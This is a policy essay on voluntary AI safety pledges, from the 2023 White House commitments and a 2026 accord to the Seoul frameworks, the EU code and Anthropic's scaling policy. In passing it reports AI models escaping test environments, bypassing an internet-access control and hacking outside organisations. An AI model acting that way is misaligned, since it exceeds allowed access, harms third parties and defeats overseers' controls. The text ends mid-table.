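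The White House changed the pledge between the July and September rounds. According to Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, the July text covered only models more powerful than the industry's current best, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. A company that lagged behind GPT-4 could have signed it and had few obligations until it caught up. The September text covered any model more powerful than the signer's own best. This gave the pledge some meaning for weaker developers, but the two groups therefore signed slightly different pledges.

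### What the signers disclosed

To measure how far companies had kept their word, Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders test its models. A company got a point if it had itself published evidence by 31 December 2024 that it met the indicator. Leaks and press reports did not count. Two researchers separately judged all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (76%) and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

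The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest with 25 points out of 30 (83.3%), and Apple lowest with four (13.3%). The weakest commitment was the security of model weights, with an average of about 17%. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on it and none got full marks. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but its scores for individual companies are too low for that.)

The highest average, 92%, was for marking AI-generated content. Half the signers made no image or audio models and got full credit because the commitment did not apply to them. That credit was worth four points, the same as the total score of Apple, which did make such models.

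These scores measure what companies disclosed about their compliance, which may differ a good deal from their actual compliance. Only one of the eight commitments obliged companies to publish anything about their conduct. A company with excellent security would score zero for it if it disclosed nothing about it, and it might have good reason not to, since a detailed description could help a thief. But at least one company met each of the three security indicators, so others could probably have disclosed more.

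The scores are an even poorer measure of the pledge effect. All 16 companies reported on their models' capabilities, for example, but the pledge effect on that indicator was probably close to zero. Wang and colleagues attribute the reporting to market forces, because a company that sells a model has to tell customers what the model can do.

Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. The pledge may have led to those agreements, or the companies might have made them anyway. Some signers also published safety frameworks after a separate pledge in Seoul in 2024, which may have raised their scores. Wang and colleagues recommended that signers of future pledges report what they have done, for instance after six months, so that the public can tell whether signing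 changed anything.

### Why later signers scored lower

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, the eight that signed in September averaged 44.6%, and Apple scored 13.3%. Apple had about five months between signing and the cut-off date. The other two groups each had more than 15 months, so lack of time doesn't explain the gap between their scores.

Average compliance falls as more signers are included, from 69% with seven to 56% with 15 and 53% with 16. This is only because the companies that joined later had lower scores. All the scores come from a single date, so they don't show whether early signers changed their behaviour as the pledge spread.

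Selection could account for the gap. The companies that were already testing their models and publishing the results had the least to fear from signing, and the White House may have approached them first for the same reason. Or the promises may have been less relevant to the later signers. Wang and colleagues point out that some signers largely don't develop models, and a company with few model weights has little to publish about protecting them. They guess that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better, which is compatible with either explanation.

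The same pattern would appear if commitment weakened as more companies signed. The first seven companies got most of the attention, and a company may feel less bound by its promise as one of 15 signatories than as one of seven.

The average scores of 69.0% for the July companies and 44.6% for the September companies are consistent with different effects of signing. Signing could have raised every company's score by five points, from averages of 64% and 39.6%, in which case the whole gap would be due to differences that existed before the pledge. Or both groups could have averaged 40% without signing, with signing adding 29 points to the July group's average and 4.6 to the September group's.

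To tell them apart, researchers would need to know how each company behaved before it signed. They would also have to leave out of each company's score any promises that don't apply to its business. This could raise or lower scores, because companies lost points for irrelevant promises on security but received points without doing anything for irrelevant promises on marking content. Only a gap that remained after both corrections would suggest dilution.

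Even then, the data could not show how the effect of signing depends on the participation share. All 16 companies had signed by the time Wang and colleagues scored them, so every signer faced the same share, although the groups differed in how many others had signed when they joined.

Six of the seven July signers also belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, by the end of 2024, while none of the later signers did. Forum members averaged 74.4% and the other companies 40.7%. Inflection, the only July signer outside the Forum, scored 36.7%, below the September average. One company is weak evidence, but its score is consistent with company size or Forum membership mattering more than early signing. The Forum has published guidance meant partly to help companies keep voluntary commitments, so membership may itself have improved compliance.

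Chemical companies that joined Responsible Care late were dirtier than those that stayed out, a sign of adverse selection. Wang and colleagues scored no companies outside the White House pledge, so their results can't show whether adverse selection occurred there too.

### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is his administration's name for AI. The executives were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI is now part of SpaceX (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). All the companies except SpaceX had also signed the 2023 pledge.

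The accord is fewer than 400 words long, according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of checks for companies that train and deploy frontier models. The first layer is internal controls to monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use. These cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and companies should also make sure their models don't break into other systems. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed that models had reached beyond their test environments.

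The second layer is an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds. The third is an independent outside auditor or evaluator who also assesses the controls. The fourth is an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from everyone else and makes sure the company acts on them. The signers also agreed to meet regularly to work out common standards.

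The accord has no penalties and initially had no dates. The White House published some on 3 December, after its AI task force met the six companies. Stan (2026) lists these dates in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an internal safety monitoring team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
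| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The word "aim" makes the last promise weaker than the others. The auditors also have no date by which they must finish, so a company could meet every deadline before an auditor had examined any model.

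The six companies that signed the accord had already adopted several of its measures, according to Deutscher (2026) in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*. Leading developers already had internal controls, though these sometimes failed. OpenAI, for example, had disclosed that a model involved in a breach of the AI company Hugging Face had bypassed a mechanism meant to keep it off the internet. If the accord changes what signers do, it will probably do so more through the auditors and board committees than through the controls.

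The internal team may matter more than it seems to. In 2023 the signers promised to empower their trust and safety teams, but by the end of 2024 only Google and Inflection had published enough to earn the point for that pledge. On the day of the accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). An internal team can prevent this sort of failure only if executives have to listen to it. The accord addresses this by having the board committee hear from the team directly.

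### A third of the guests, or every leading developer

The accord's participation share can be anything from about a third to 100%, depending on who counts as a peer.

The executives agreed the accord at a White House lunch. *Full list of attendees at White House AI lunch* (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026) names the 31 people who had accepted invitations. Apart from government officials, they represented 18 companies. Six of the 18 (33%) signed, or 40% if three investment firms are excluded. Both figures would be lower if they included any companies that declined the invitation.

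The share of signers is much higher among American frontier developers. A strict count includes Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, all of which signed. Nvidia also signed, but this count excludes it because its main business is selling chips to the others. A broader count adds Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft, which also train their own models, and gives six signers out of eight. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder both came to the lunch, but neither company signed, as Stan (2026) reported in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*.

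No Chinese company signed. There is no settled list of Chinese frontier developers, so the table uses illustrative counts of four and eight. The four might be Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu.

| Peer group | Signers in the group | Participation share |
|---|---|---|
| 18 companies on the guest list | 6 | 33% |
| 15 of those, without investment firms | 6 | 40% |
| 5 leading American developers | 5 | 100% |
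| 8 American developers, on a broader count | 6 | 75% |
| The leading 5 and 4 Chinese developers | 5 | 56% |
| The broader 8 and 8 Chinese developers | 6 | 38% |

Going by the guest list, the accord just reached a proposed 30% threshold for critical mass. That figure has no bearing on whether OpenAI will keep its promise, and it would have been different if the White House had invited fewer of the makers of memory chips and security software who were among the guests.

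Which peers matter depends on the part of the accord. Hiring an auditor costs a company of this size very little and doesn't have to delay any product, so it hardly matters how many rivals do the same. But if an auditor finds that a control doesn't work and the company has to hold back a model while it fixes the problem, customers may go to any competitor with a comparable model, including Microsoft, Amazon or a Chinese developer. The lower shares at the bottom of the table are the better guide for the decision to hold back a model.

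A third purpose of the accord may be to persuade Congress that the industry can regulate itself. In that case, the peers are the companies that Congress would otherwise regulate, and signatures from nearly all of them would help make the case whether or not any of them changed its conduct.

### The argument over self-policing

Supporters see the accord as a first step that companies could take at once. Zuckerberg told reporters it was "a start" and something the whole industry could agree on. The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026) quotes him saying the aim was to give Americans and customers confidence that the technology works as intended. Huang said that safety and innovation don't conflict. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance argued for working with the companies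 instead of regulating them.

They could also point out that Congress had passed no general AI safety law. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that House Speaker Mike Johnson said technical progress had made earlier proposals for legislation obsolete and that consensus was "elusive". The accord leaves open whether its steps will later become law. The companies also accepted deadlines two months after signing, which somewhat supports the claim that the first text was only a beginning.

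Trump defended the accord by arguing that the models are too complex for outsiders to inspect, but the accord's third layer consists of outside auditors.

Critics object mainly to the lack of enforcement. According to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026), Trump called the accord "morally binding", and safety advocates replied that this does not make it enforceable. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies would reduce the risks. In his view, that race drives companies to make unsafe decisions, and the public bears the consequences.

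Pascal's point about who bears the costs is the stronger one, because a pledge without penalties can still work. Responsible Care had none and seems to have reduced accidents, probably because accidents were expensive for the companies that had them. AI developers have similar reasons to prevent some failures. OpenAI faces a class-action lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach, and Anthropic warned prospective investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". A company has a motive to act on an auditor's good advice when victims can sue. That motive is weaker when harms are spread over millions of people or are too large for any company to pay for, and in those cases the accord does little to offset competitive pressure.

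Weak standards may also limit what the accord's auditors can accomplish, as they did for Responsible Care's auditors. The AI companies have promised "minimum internal standards" by the end of January, and each will presumably write its own. An auditor could then truthfully report that a company met its standard even if the standard was too low.

Still, the accord improves on the 2023 pledge in some ways. Wang and colleagues recommended that commitments be precise, suit the companies that make them, and allow the public to check compliance. Hiring an auditor by 31 December is much more precise than "advancing AI safety research", one of the 2023 promises. The accord also applies to companies that train and deploy frontier models, whereas the 2023 signers included software companies with few models of their own. The improvement in public checking is less clear. The auditors and internal team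 report to a board committee, so the public would learn little unless companies chose to publish the reports.

Amodei signed but was more cautious than the others. He told reporters that the technology had "very real risks" and that how to address them was still under discussion. He may have thought the accord was worth signing because it did no harm and might lead to something stricter. If so, his signature is weak evidence that he expected the accord itself to work.

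### Growth in waves and signing on one day

The 2023 pledge more than doubled in size over its later rounds, but it hardly grew among frontier developers. The July text named five models as examples of the frontier, made by Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. All four companies signed in the first round, so by that measure the participation share was 100% from the start. The later rounds added companies such as Adobe and Salesforce, which gave the first signers little reason to worry less about losing business to a rival. The pledge's growth therefore did not test what happens when a larger share of direct competitors join.

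The waves also don't show that signers were waiting for one another, as people do in Granovetter's model. Eight companies signed together two months after the first wave, but they could have done so either because they had been waiting for others to go first or because the White House had left them until the second meeting.

The idea for the 2026 accord came out of a conversation between Zuckerberg and Johnson at a state dinner the week before, according to *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026). Zuckerberg then circulated a draft, and Huang helped gather support among the other guests. They were a critical mass in Oliver and colleagues' sense, a few people who do most of the early work in a joint effort. Because the executives were all in the same room, each could see who else was signing, so the accord needed no formal clause to remove most of the risk of signing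 alone.

But the accord, like Responsible Care, offers no intermediate levels of participation to compare. If the six companies keep their promises, they might have done so even if only three, or one, had signed. If they don't, it may be because too few companies signed or because the promises would have failed no matter how many did.

The effect of signing should be easier to measure for the accord than for the 2023 pledge. The accord's deadlines are specific enough for outsiders to check, provided the companies announce what they have done, and the signers can be compared with Microsoft and Amazon, similar companies that did not sign. On Wang and colleagues' scores for keeping the 2023 promises, Microsoft and Amazon averaged 70% and the five accord signers with a score averaged 71%, so there is no sign that the accord attracted companies with better or worse records.

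If the six signers have auditors and board committees in February 2027 and Microsoft and Amazon don't, signing probably had some effect. If all eight have them, the cause could be lawsuits, investors or fear of legislation, though Microsoft and Amazon might also have copied the signers. Two companies are a very small comparison group, and either could have its own reasons for its choice.

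## The Seoul commitments and the EU Code of Practice

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit in February 2025. A safety framework is a policy on which model capabilities call for which safeguards. Unlike most of the White House promises of 2023, the Seoul promise required a visible result by a set date, so outsiders can count who kept it and when. But lawmakers in Europe and the United States were soon writing similar requirements into law, so it is hard to tell how much effect the promise itself had.

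### What the companies promised

Britain and South Korea hosted the summit online. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*, the sixteen original signers included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, Cohere, Mistral AI, G42, the Technology Innovation Institute, Naver, Samsung and Zhipu. The other three were Inflection, Meta and xAI. Four more companies signed later: 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia. The UK government last added to its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 7 February 2025, three days before the next summit opened in Paris.

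Each company promised to assess the risks of its most advanced models and to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company could reduce it. The framework also had to explain how the company would keep risks below those thresholds. A company that could not do so promised not to develop or deploy the model at all. This promise could force a company to give up its main product, but each company chose its own thresholds, and nobody could penalise it for setting them too high.

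There was already some reason to doubt that developers would keep promises made at summits. At Bletchley Park six months earlier, four leading developers had agreed to let governments test models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report from April 2024 that three of the four had not yet provided that access. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the Seoul promises but said regulation would have to accompany them.

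### Twelve frameworks

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, has tracked the frameworks since 2024. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) notes that three companies had published one before the summit. METR counted twelve companies in the March 2025 edition and still counted twelve in December 2025. The Centre for the Governance of AI, another research organisation, also counted twelve in March 2026.

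| Date | Frameworks published | Companies added since the previous date | Share of the eventual 20 signers |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024, before the summit | 3 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | 15% |
| End of August 2024 | 5 | Magic, Naver | 25% |
| March 2025 | 12 | Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Nvidia | 60% |
| December 2025 | 12 | none | 60% |
| March 2026 | 12 | none | 60% |

Therefore, 60% of the signers had kept their promise to publish, or 55% if xAI's document is excluded because the company labelled it a draft. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signers that had published nothing suitable: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

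The pledge's effect on publication must be smaller than 60%, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published their frameworks before they signed. Unless the approaching summit prompted one of them to publish early, signing can account for at most nine of the twelve frameworks. Some of those nine companies might have published a framework without signing.

Nine of the eleven American signers published a framework, but only three of the nine from other countries did. None of the three Chinese companies published one. Copying earlier publishers would not by itself explain this gap, because Zhipu had as many examples to copy as Amazon did. American companies may have counted only one another as peers, or they may have responded to the same American customers, journalists and legislators.

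### Seven frameworks at one deadline

The jump from five frameworks to twelve looks like a critical mass at 25% of the 20 companies. Granovetter's threshold model can reproduce the counts exactly if three companies would publish regardless of what others did, two more would publish once three had, another seven once five had, and the remaining eight only once more than twelve had. The count then goes from three to five to twelve and stops.

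But the counts would have been the same if the companies had ignored one another. The seven frameworks appeared around the Paris summit in February 2025, when they were due, and most came out within about a week of one another. If each of the seven companies had put off the work until the deadline, the jump would have been just as large, however many others had already published.

The coming EU law could also explain the timing. The Council of the European Union gave the AI Act its final approval on 21 May 2024, the day the Seoul promises were announced. Developers of the most powerful models knew they would have to assess and reduce severe risks under the Act from August 2025. A company that would need a written policy for European officials by then had good reason to finish one in time for the February summit.

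The small number of companies, about twenty, is part of the difficulty, but the larger problem is that they all saw the same number of published frameworks at the same time. Bearman and Brückner could compare students in schools where 5% had pledged with students in schools where 30% had, all in the same year. The AI industry is more like a single school. Whenever the number of published frameworks rose, time had also passed, and government attitudes and model capabilities had changed. Even with two hundred companies, researchers could not separate these influences if all the companies saw the same number.

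A large company's lawyers and engineers probably need months to agree on a safety framework, so companies that published theirs within days of one another can't have been reacting to one another's documents. They may still have been reacting to what they expected others to do, since no company would want to arrive at the Paris summit as the only one without a framework.

The deadline also explains what happened afterwards better than imitation does. If published frameworks encouraged other companies to publish, twelve frameworks should have encouraged the remaining signers more than five had, but METR's count did not change for the rest of 2025. The eight remaining signers may have been the hardest to persuade, but the simpler explanation is that missing the deadline had no consequences.

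### What the frameworks contain

A count of frameworks includes every published document, however weak. In late 2025 SaferAI, a French research organisation, scored all twelve against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Few companies had given a figure for how much risk they would accept, or said which capabilities would make them pause development, though the Seoul commitments included defining intolerable risk.

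SaferAI also calculated that a company could have scored 52% by adopting the best practice for each criterion from any of the twelve frameworks. Quality could therefore improve as more companies publish frameworks, provided that they copy the strongest parts of one another's documents. They could just as easily copy the weakest parts, because a company with a vague policy is less conspicuous when several others have one.

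Even the most detailed frameworks can be hard for outsiders to check. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) examined Anthropic's policy, which set limits on acceptable risk based on a model's capabilities, such as the ability to help someone build a biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic had not explained how it chose these limits. It kept a list of specific capabilities that would call for stronger safeguards, but shared it only with selected organisations. There is a sensible reason for secrecy, since the list might help someone planning an attack, but without it the public can't tell whether a model has reached the threshold for stronger safeguards.

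Companies' safety policies also change while the number of participating companies stays the same. METR lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, five of them from 2026. The February 2026 revision changed what the company had promised to do if competitors were less careful.

### A voluntary code attached to a law

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. The chapter on safety and security applies only to the few companies whose models are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Those companies must have a safety framework and give it to the Commission's AI Office, but need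 not publish all of it.

Signing the code changes how a company shows that it complies with the AI Act, but the Act's obligations are the same for companies that don't sign. A signer can point to the code, which reduces paperwork and gives it more certainty about what officials will accept. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, signers also gain trust because they are open about their methods, while other providers have to demonstrate compliance by other means.

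The code saves the first company to sign nearly as much legal work as it saves the twentieth, so companies have a reason to sign regardless of how many others have. Critical mass therefore matters less here than it would for a promise that exposes lone signers to losses.

Signatures also clustered around a deadline. The Commission let companies join at any time but asked existing providers to sign before 1 August 2025, the day before the Act's obligations took effect. It announced about 26 signers that day, as Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews, and few companies joined later.

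By April 2026 the European Commission listed 28 companies that had signed the whole code, and by September it listed 21. Eight small organisations, including Accexible, Lawise and Cyber Institute, were no longer listed, and AI Studio Delta had joined. The Commission gave no reason. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were all still listed, so the change made almost no difference to how many powerful models the code covered.

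Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security in EU's* (2025) reported. The company objected to other parts of the code, particularly the copyright rules. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. No major Chinese developer is on the list of signatories.

Of the five leading American developers, 60% signed the whole code and 80% signed the safety chapter. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes the signers as most of the relevant providers, which is fair if only Western companies are counted. Adding just four Chinese developers to the five would reduce the share for the safety chapter to 44%.

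### What happened to the companies that refused

For the first year, the AI Office could discuss compliance with companies but not enforce it. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, test models and order safety measures. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or have a model taken off the market. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* predicted that the office's first months of enforcement would determine whether companies treated the code as a serious standard or a "voluntary gesture".

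The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. Developers of the most advanced models were also asked how they prevent theft and monitor their models after release. Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the commissioner in charge, Henna Virkkunen, would not name the recipients, but said that some providers had been left out because the Commission was already in close contact with them. A company that had signed and cooperated might therefore have had fewer questions to answer.

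Meta does not appear to have paid any penalty under these rules by early December 2026. Signing was voluntary, so it could not have been fined for refusing. *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (Bertuzzi, 2026) called Meta the notable exception among leading Western companies, but the Act applies to it as much as to the others. In October Meta released a more powerful model, Muse Wonder, without saying whether it would publish the weights. *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026) notes that truly open models are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork. But that exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so it is unlikely to help Meta much with a frontier model.

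Two companies that did sign, OpenAI and Anthropic, have come under more public pressure. The Commission is investigating them over AI agents that hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that officials asked both companies in November for more details, including how they had changed their safety practices. It also describes an open letter that urged the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims, since the strictest obligations depend on what companies declare about themselves.

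These investigations show that signing offers little protection once something has gone wrong. They followed serious incidents, so they aren't evidence that signing itself attracts investigations. Signing was also a poor guide to a company's wider safety record. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter AI rules, grades companies on their frameworks, governance, research and other safety practices.

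| Company | Safety framework on METR's list | EU code | Result in the 2026 index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Signed | Highest grade |
| Meta | Yes | Refused | Fourth, up from sixth |
| xAI | Yes, as a draft | Safety chapter only | Seventh, failing grade |
| Mistral | No | Signed | Last, failing grade |
| DeepSeek | No | Not signed | Failing grade |

Meta improved after refusing the code, while Mistral signed it in full and came last. Five companies are too few to establish a general pattern, and a company with poor practices may gain the most from the code's guidance. But we can't infer from a signature that a company is careful, or from Meta's refusal that it is unusually careless.

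By late 2026, refusing to sign the code also mattered less. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the lawyer Andreas Mätzler concluded that the office expects companies either to sign the code or to comply with its three chapters in some other way. If he is right, Meta is still expected to do most of what the code requires, even though it refused to sign. Any difference between signers and non-signers should then shrink, even if the code has a large effect on both.

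### California and New York

Two American states have made parts of the frameworks compulsory. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and what thresholds they use. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

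Under SB 53, a company that fails to follow its own framework can be fined up to $1 million, where before it risked only embarrassment. But the company still writes the framework, and may weaken it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The most demanding Seoul promise, to hold back a model whose risks are intolerable, is enforceable under the law only if a company includes it in its framework.

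New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties from 2027 and gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. Neither state's law depends on how many companies have signed a pledge. A developer that meets the size thresholds has to comply even if it never signed the Seoul commitments, and a small signer such as Magic may be exempt.

### Whether the pledges led to the laws

Some of this history suggests that a pledge can succeed by preparing the way for law. Once most leading developers have published frameworks, legislators who want to make frameworks mandatory can show that the work is affordable, and companies that already do it have less reason to object. California's legislature noted in SB 53 that major developers already published frameworks as an industry practice, but that their reporting was uneven. Anthropic, the first company to publish a framework, endorsed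 the bill.

A year earlier, when five companies had frameworks, California's governor had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. Twelve companies had them by the time he signed SB 53. SB 1047 would have required outside audits and the ability to shut a model down, whereas SB 53 mostly requires companies to disclose and follow their own policies. The governor might have signed the milder bill in 2024 too, so the two decisions don't establish a critical mass for legislation between five and twelve companies.

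The Seoul commitments can't have made the EU's AI Act possible, because lawmakers decided to cover large language models after ChatGPT appeared in 2022 and had finished the Act when only three companies had frameworks. The existing frameworks probably did help the experts who drafted the Code of Practice decide what to ask for.

The laws also make it much harder to measure what the pledges achieved. Since August 2025, every company that offers a powerful model in Europe has had to manage the model's risks, whether or not it signed anything. If Meta now tests its models as carefully as Google does, the cause could be the Act, Meta's Seoul pledge, fear of lawsuits or commercial interest. The Seoul pledges came fifteen months before these legal duties took effect, but companies already knew the law was coming, so it may have influenced them then too.

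Both accounts are probably right about different things. The frameworks made California's law easier to pass, and the laws have since made it almost impossible to estimate the separate effect of signing. Three or four well-known companies may be enough to persuade legislators that a safeguard is practical, even if that is too few to keep careful companies from losing customers to less careful rivals.

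## AI company promises that depend on what competitors do

A company that expects to lose business by being careful can make its promise depend on what its competitors do. Several leading AI developers have done this. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the easiest case to follow because the company publishes each new version with a log of the changes. In 2023 the company promised strong safeguards that it might relax if a rival behaved recklessly enough. Since February 2026 it has promised more modest safeguards, which it will strengthen in some circumstances if its rivals are careful too.

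### From a promise to pause to industry-wide recommendations

Anthropic's 2023 policy matched levels of AI capability with the safeguards each would require. If Anthropic couldn't put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, it would pause development and deployment, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

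Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy included an escape clause from the start. At first it covered only an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help to prevent it. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the clause so that it could also lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. If it did so, it would also press the US government to regulate.

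Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), published on 24 February. The new version separated what the company planned to do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. The company's own plans included keeping its existing protections against people who want help with chemical or biological weapons, such as filters on the model's answers and limits on who can bypass them. Security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model's weights, which had been one of the company's own commitments, became a recommendation to the industry.

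Anthropic made four smaller revisions between April and July. In the April notes, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it was free to pause in any circumstances, without committing it to do so. On 2 December, Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4, of 8 July, as the current policy. Another change may come soon, because the company plans to publish a framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

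### The case for changing the promise

Anthropic's reason was a collective action problem. The risk to society depends on every developer, so if one paused while the others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace of development. The company that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic said this situation had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

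Suppose five companies each have a fifth of all users, and one of them sells models that carry half as much risk per user as the others'. If that company pauses and its users move to its rivals, the total risk rises by 11%, because the safest models have left the market. This assumes that the pause doesn't change how the rivals behave. Williams and Freund think a pause by Anthropic might have changed their behavior, since it would have been a credible signal that the company took the danger seriously, and could have prompted governments to address the collective action problem.

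The argument also favours what a company with investors would want to do anyway. It could still be right, but this is a reason to look closely at its assumption that Anthropic's presence among the leaders makes the other companies safer.

Anthropic also rewrote its policy because the old one could compromise the company's honesty. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, so the company had an incentive to find that it hadn't. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic reported that its Claude Opus 4.6 model could not yet fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. It also said that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like.

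Crossing that threshold would have obliged Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own. The new policy replaced the threshold with a higher one and no longer required the explanation. Given the dates, Anthropic could plausibly say that the February assessment showed why the old rules needed to change, and a critic could plausibly say that the company raised the threshold just as its models were reaching it.

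### The dispute over the earlier promise

Critics replied that Anthropic had presented the earlier promise as unconditional. Some recalled employees telling them that the policy bound the company. In its log for October 2024, Anthropic described its "commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards and did not mention competitors, although it widened the policy's escape clause in the same version. Williams and Freund agree that the company gave the impression of a binding promise and failed to correct it. They also report that Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, said its biggest change was the move away from implied unilateral commitments to pause.

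Williams and Freund have mixed views on Anthropic's decision to drop the commitment. They were rather negative at first, mainly because they thought it made the company more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They became more positive when they considered the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, which it believed would have left it behind. It could also have kept the promise and used the escape clause when the time came, which would have given it a reason to argue that any added risk was small. Williams and Freund preferred its choice to drop the promise and explain why.

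Williams and Freund also valued what Anthropic added. The company now publishes a report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models, including some it uses only internally. If it justifies going ahead partly by citing the risks that other companies' models already pose, its board and an independent trust must approve the report. But the company still sets its own goals and grades its own progress in most cases. Williams and Freund thought it could have made more promises that didn't depend on anyone else, such as minimum staffing for safety work.

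One of their worries is that the many developers who modelled their safety frameworks on Anthropic's might treat its revision as an excuse to weaken their own without adding anything in return. That would resemble Granovetter's reverse bandwagon, in which one departure prompts others.

The old promise probably changed Anthropic's conduct. The company says the promise forced it to do work that would otherwise have been hard to prioritise, and Karnofsky has stressed how much effort the current protections took. It is less clear whether Anthropic would ever have paused, and Williams and Freund already thought a pause unlikely.

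### Which way the default points

Williams and Freund point out that the strongest safeguards in Anthropic's policy depended on competitors both before and after the company rewrote it. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could lower them if its competitors didn't have similar ones. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will adopt stronger ones only if its competitors do or if it has a clear lead.

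Anthropic used to need evidence that a rival was careless before it relaxed its safeguards. Now it has to strengthen them only if there is evidence that its rivals are careful. This change might make little difference if Anthropic knew exactly what its rivals were doing, since it would be strict when they all were and could be less strict when one was not. It matters when Anthropic lacks the information to tell, which the company expects will often be the case.

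### The three scenarios in Appendix A

Appendix A of the current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists the promises that depend on competitors.

| Scenario | Evidence Anthropic needs | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
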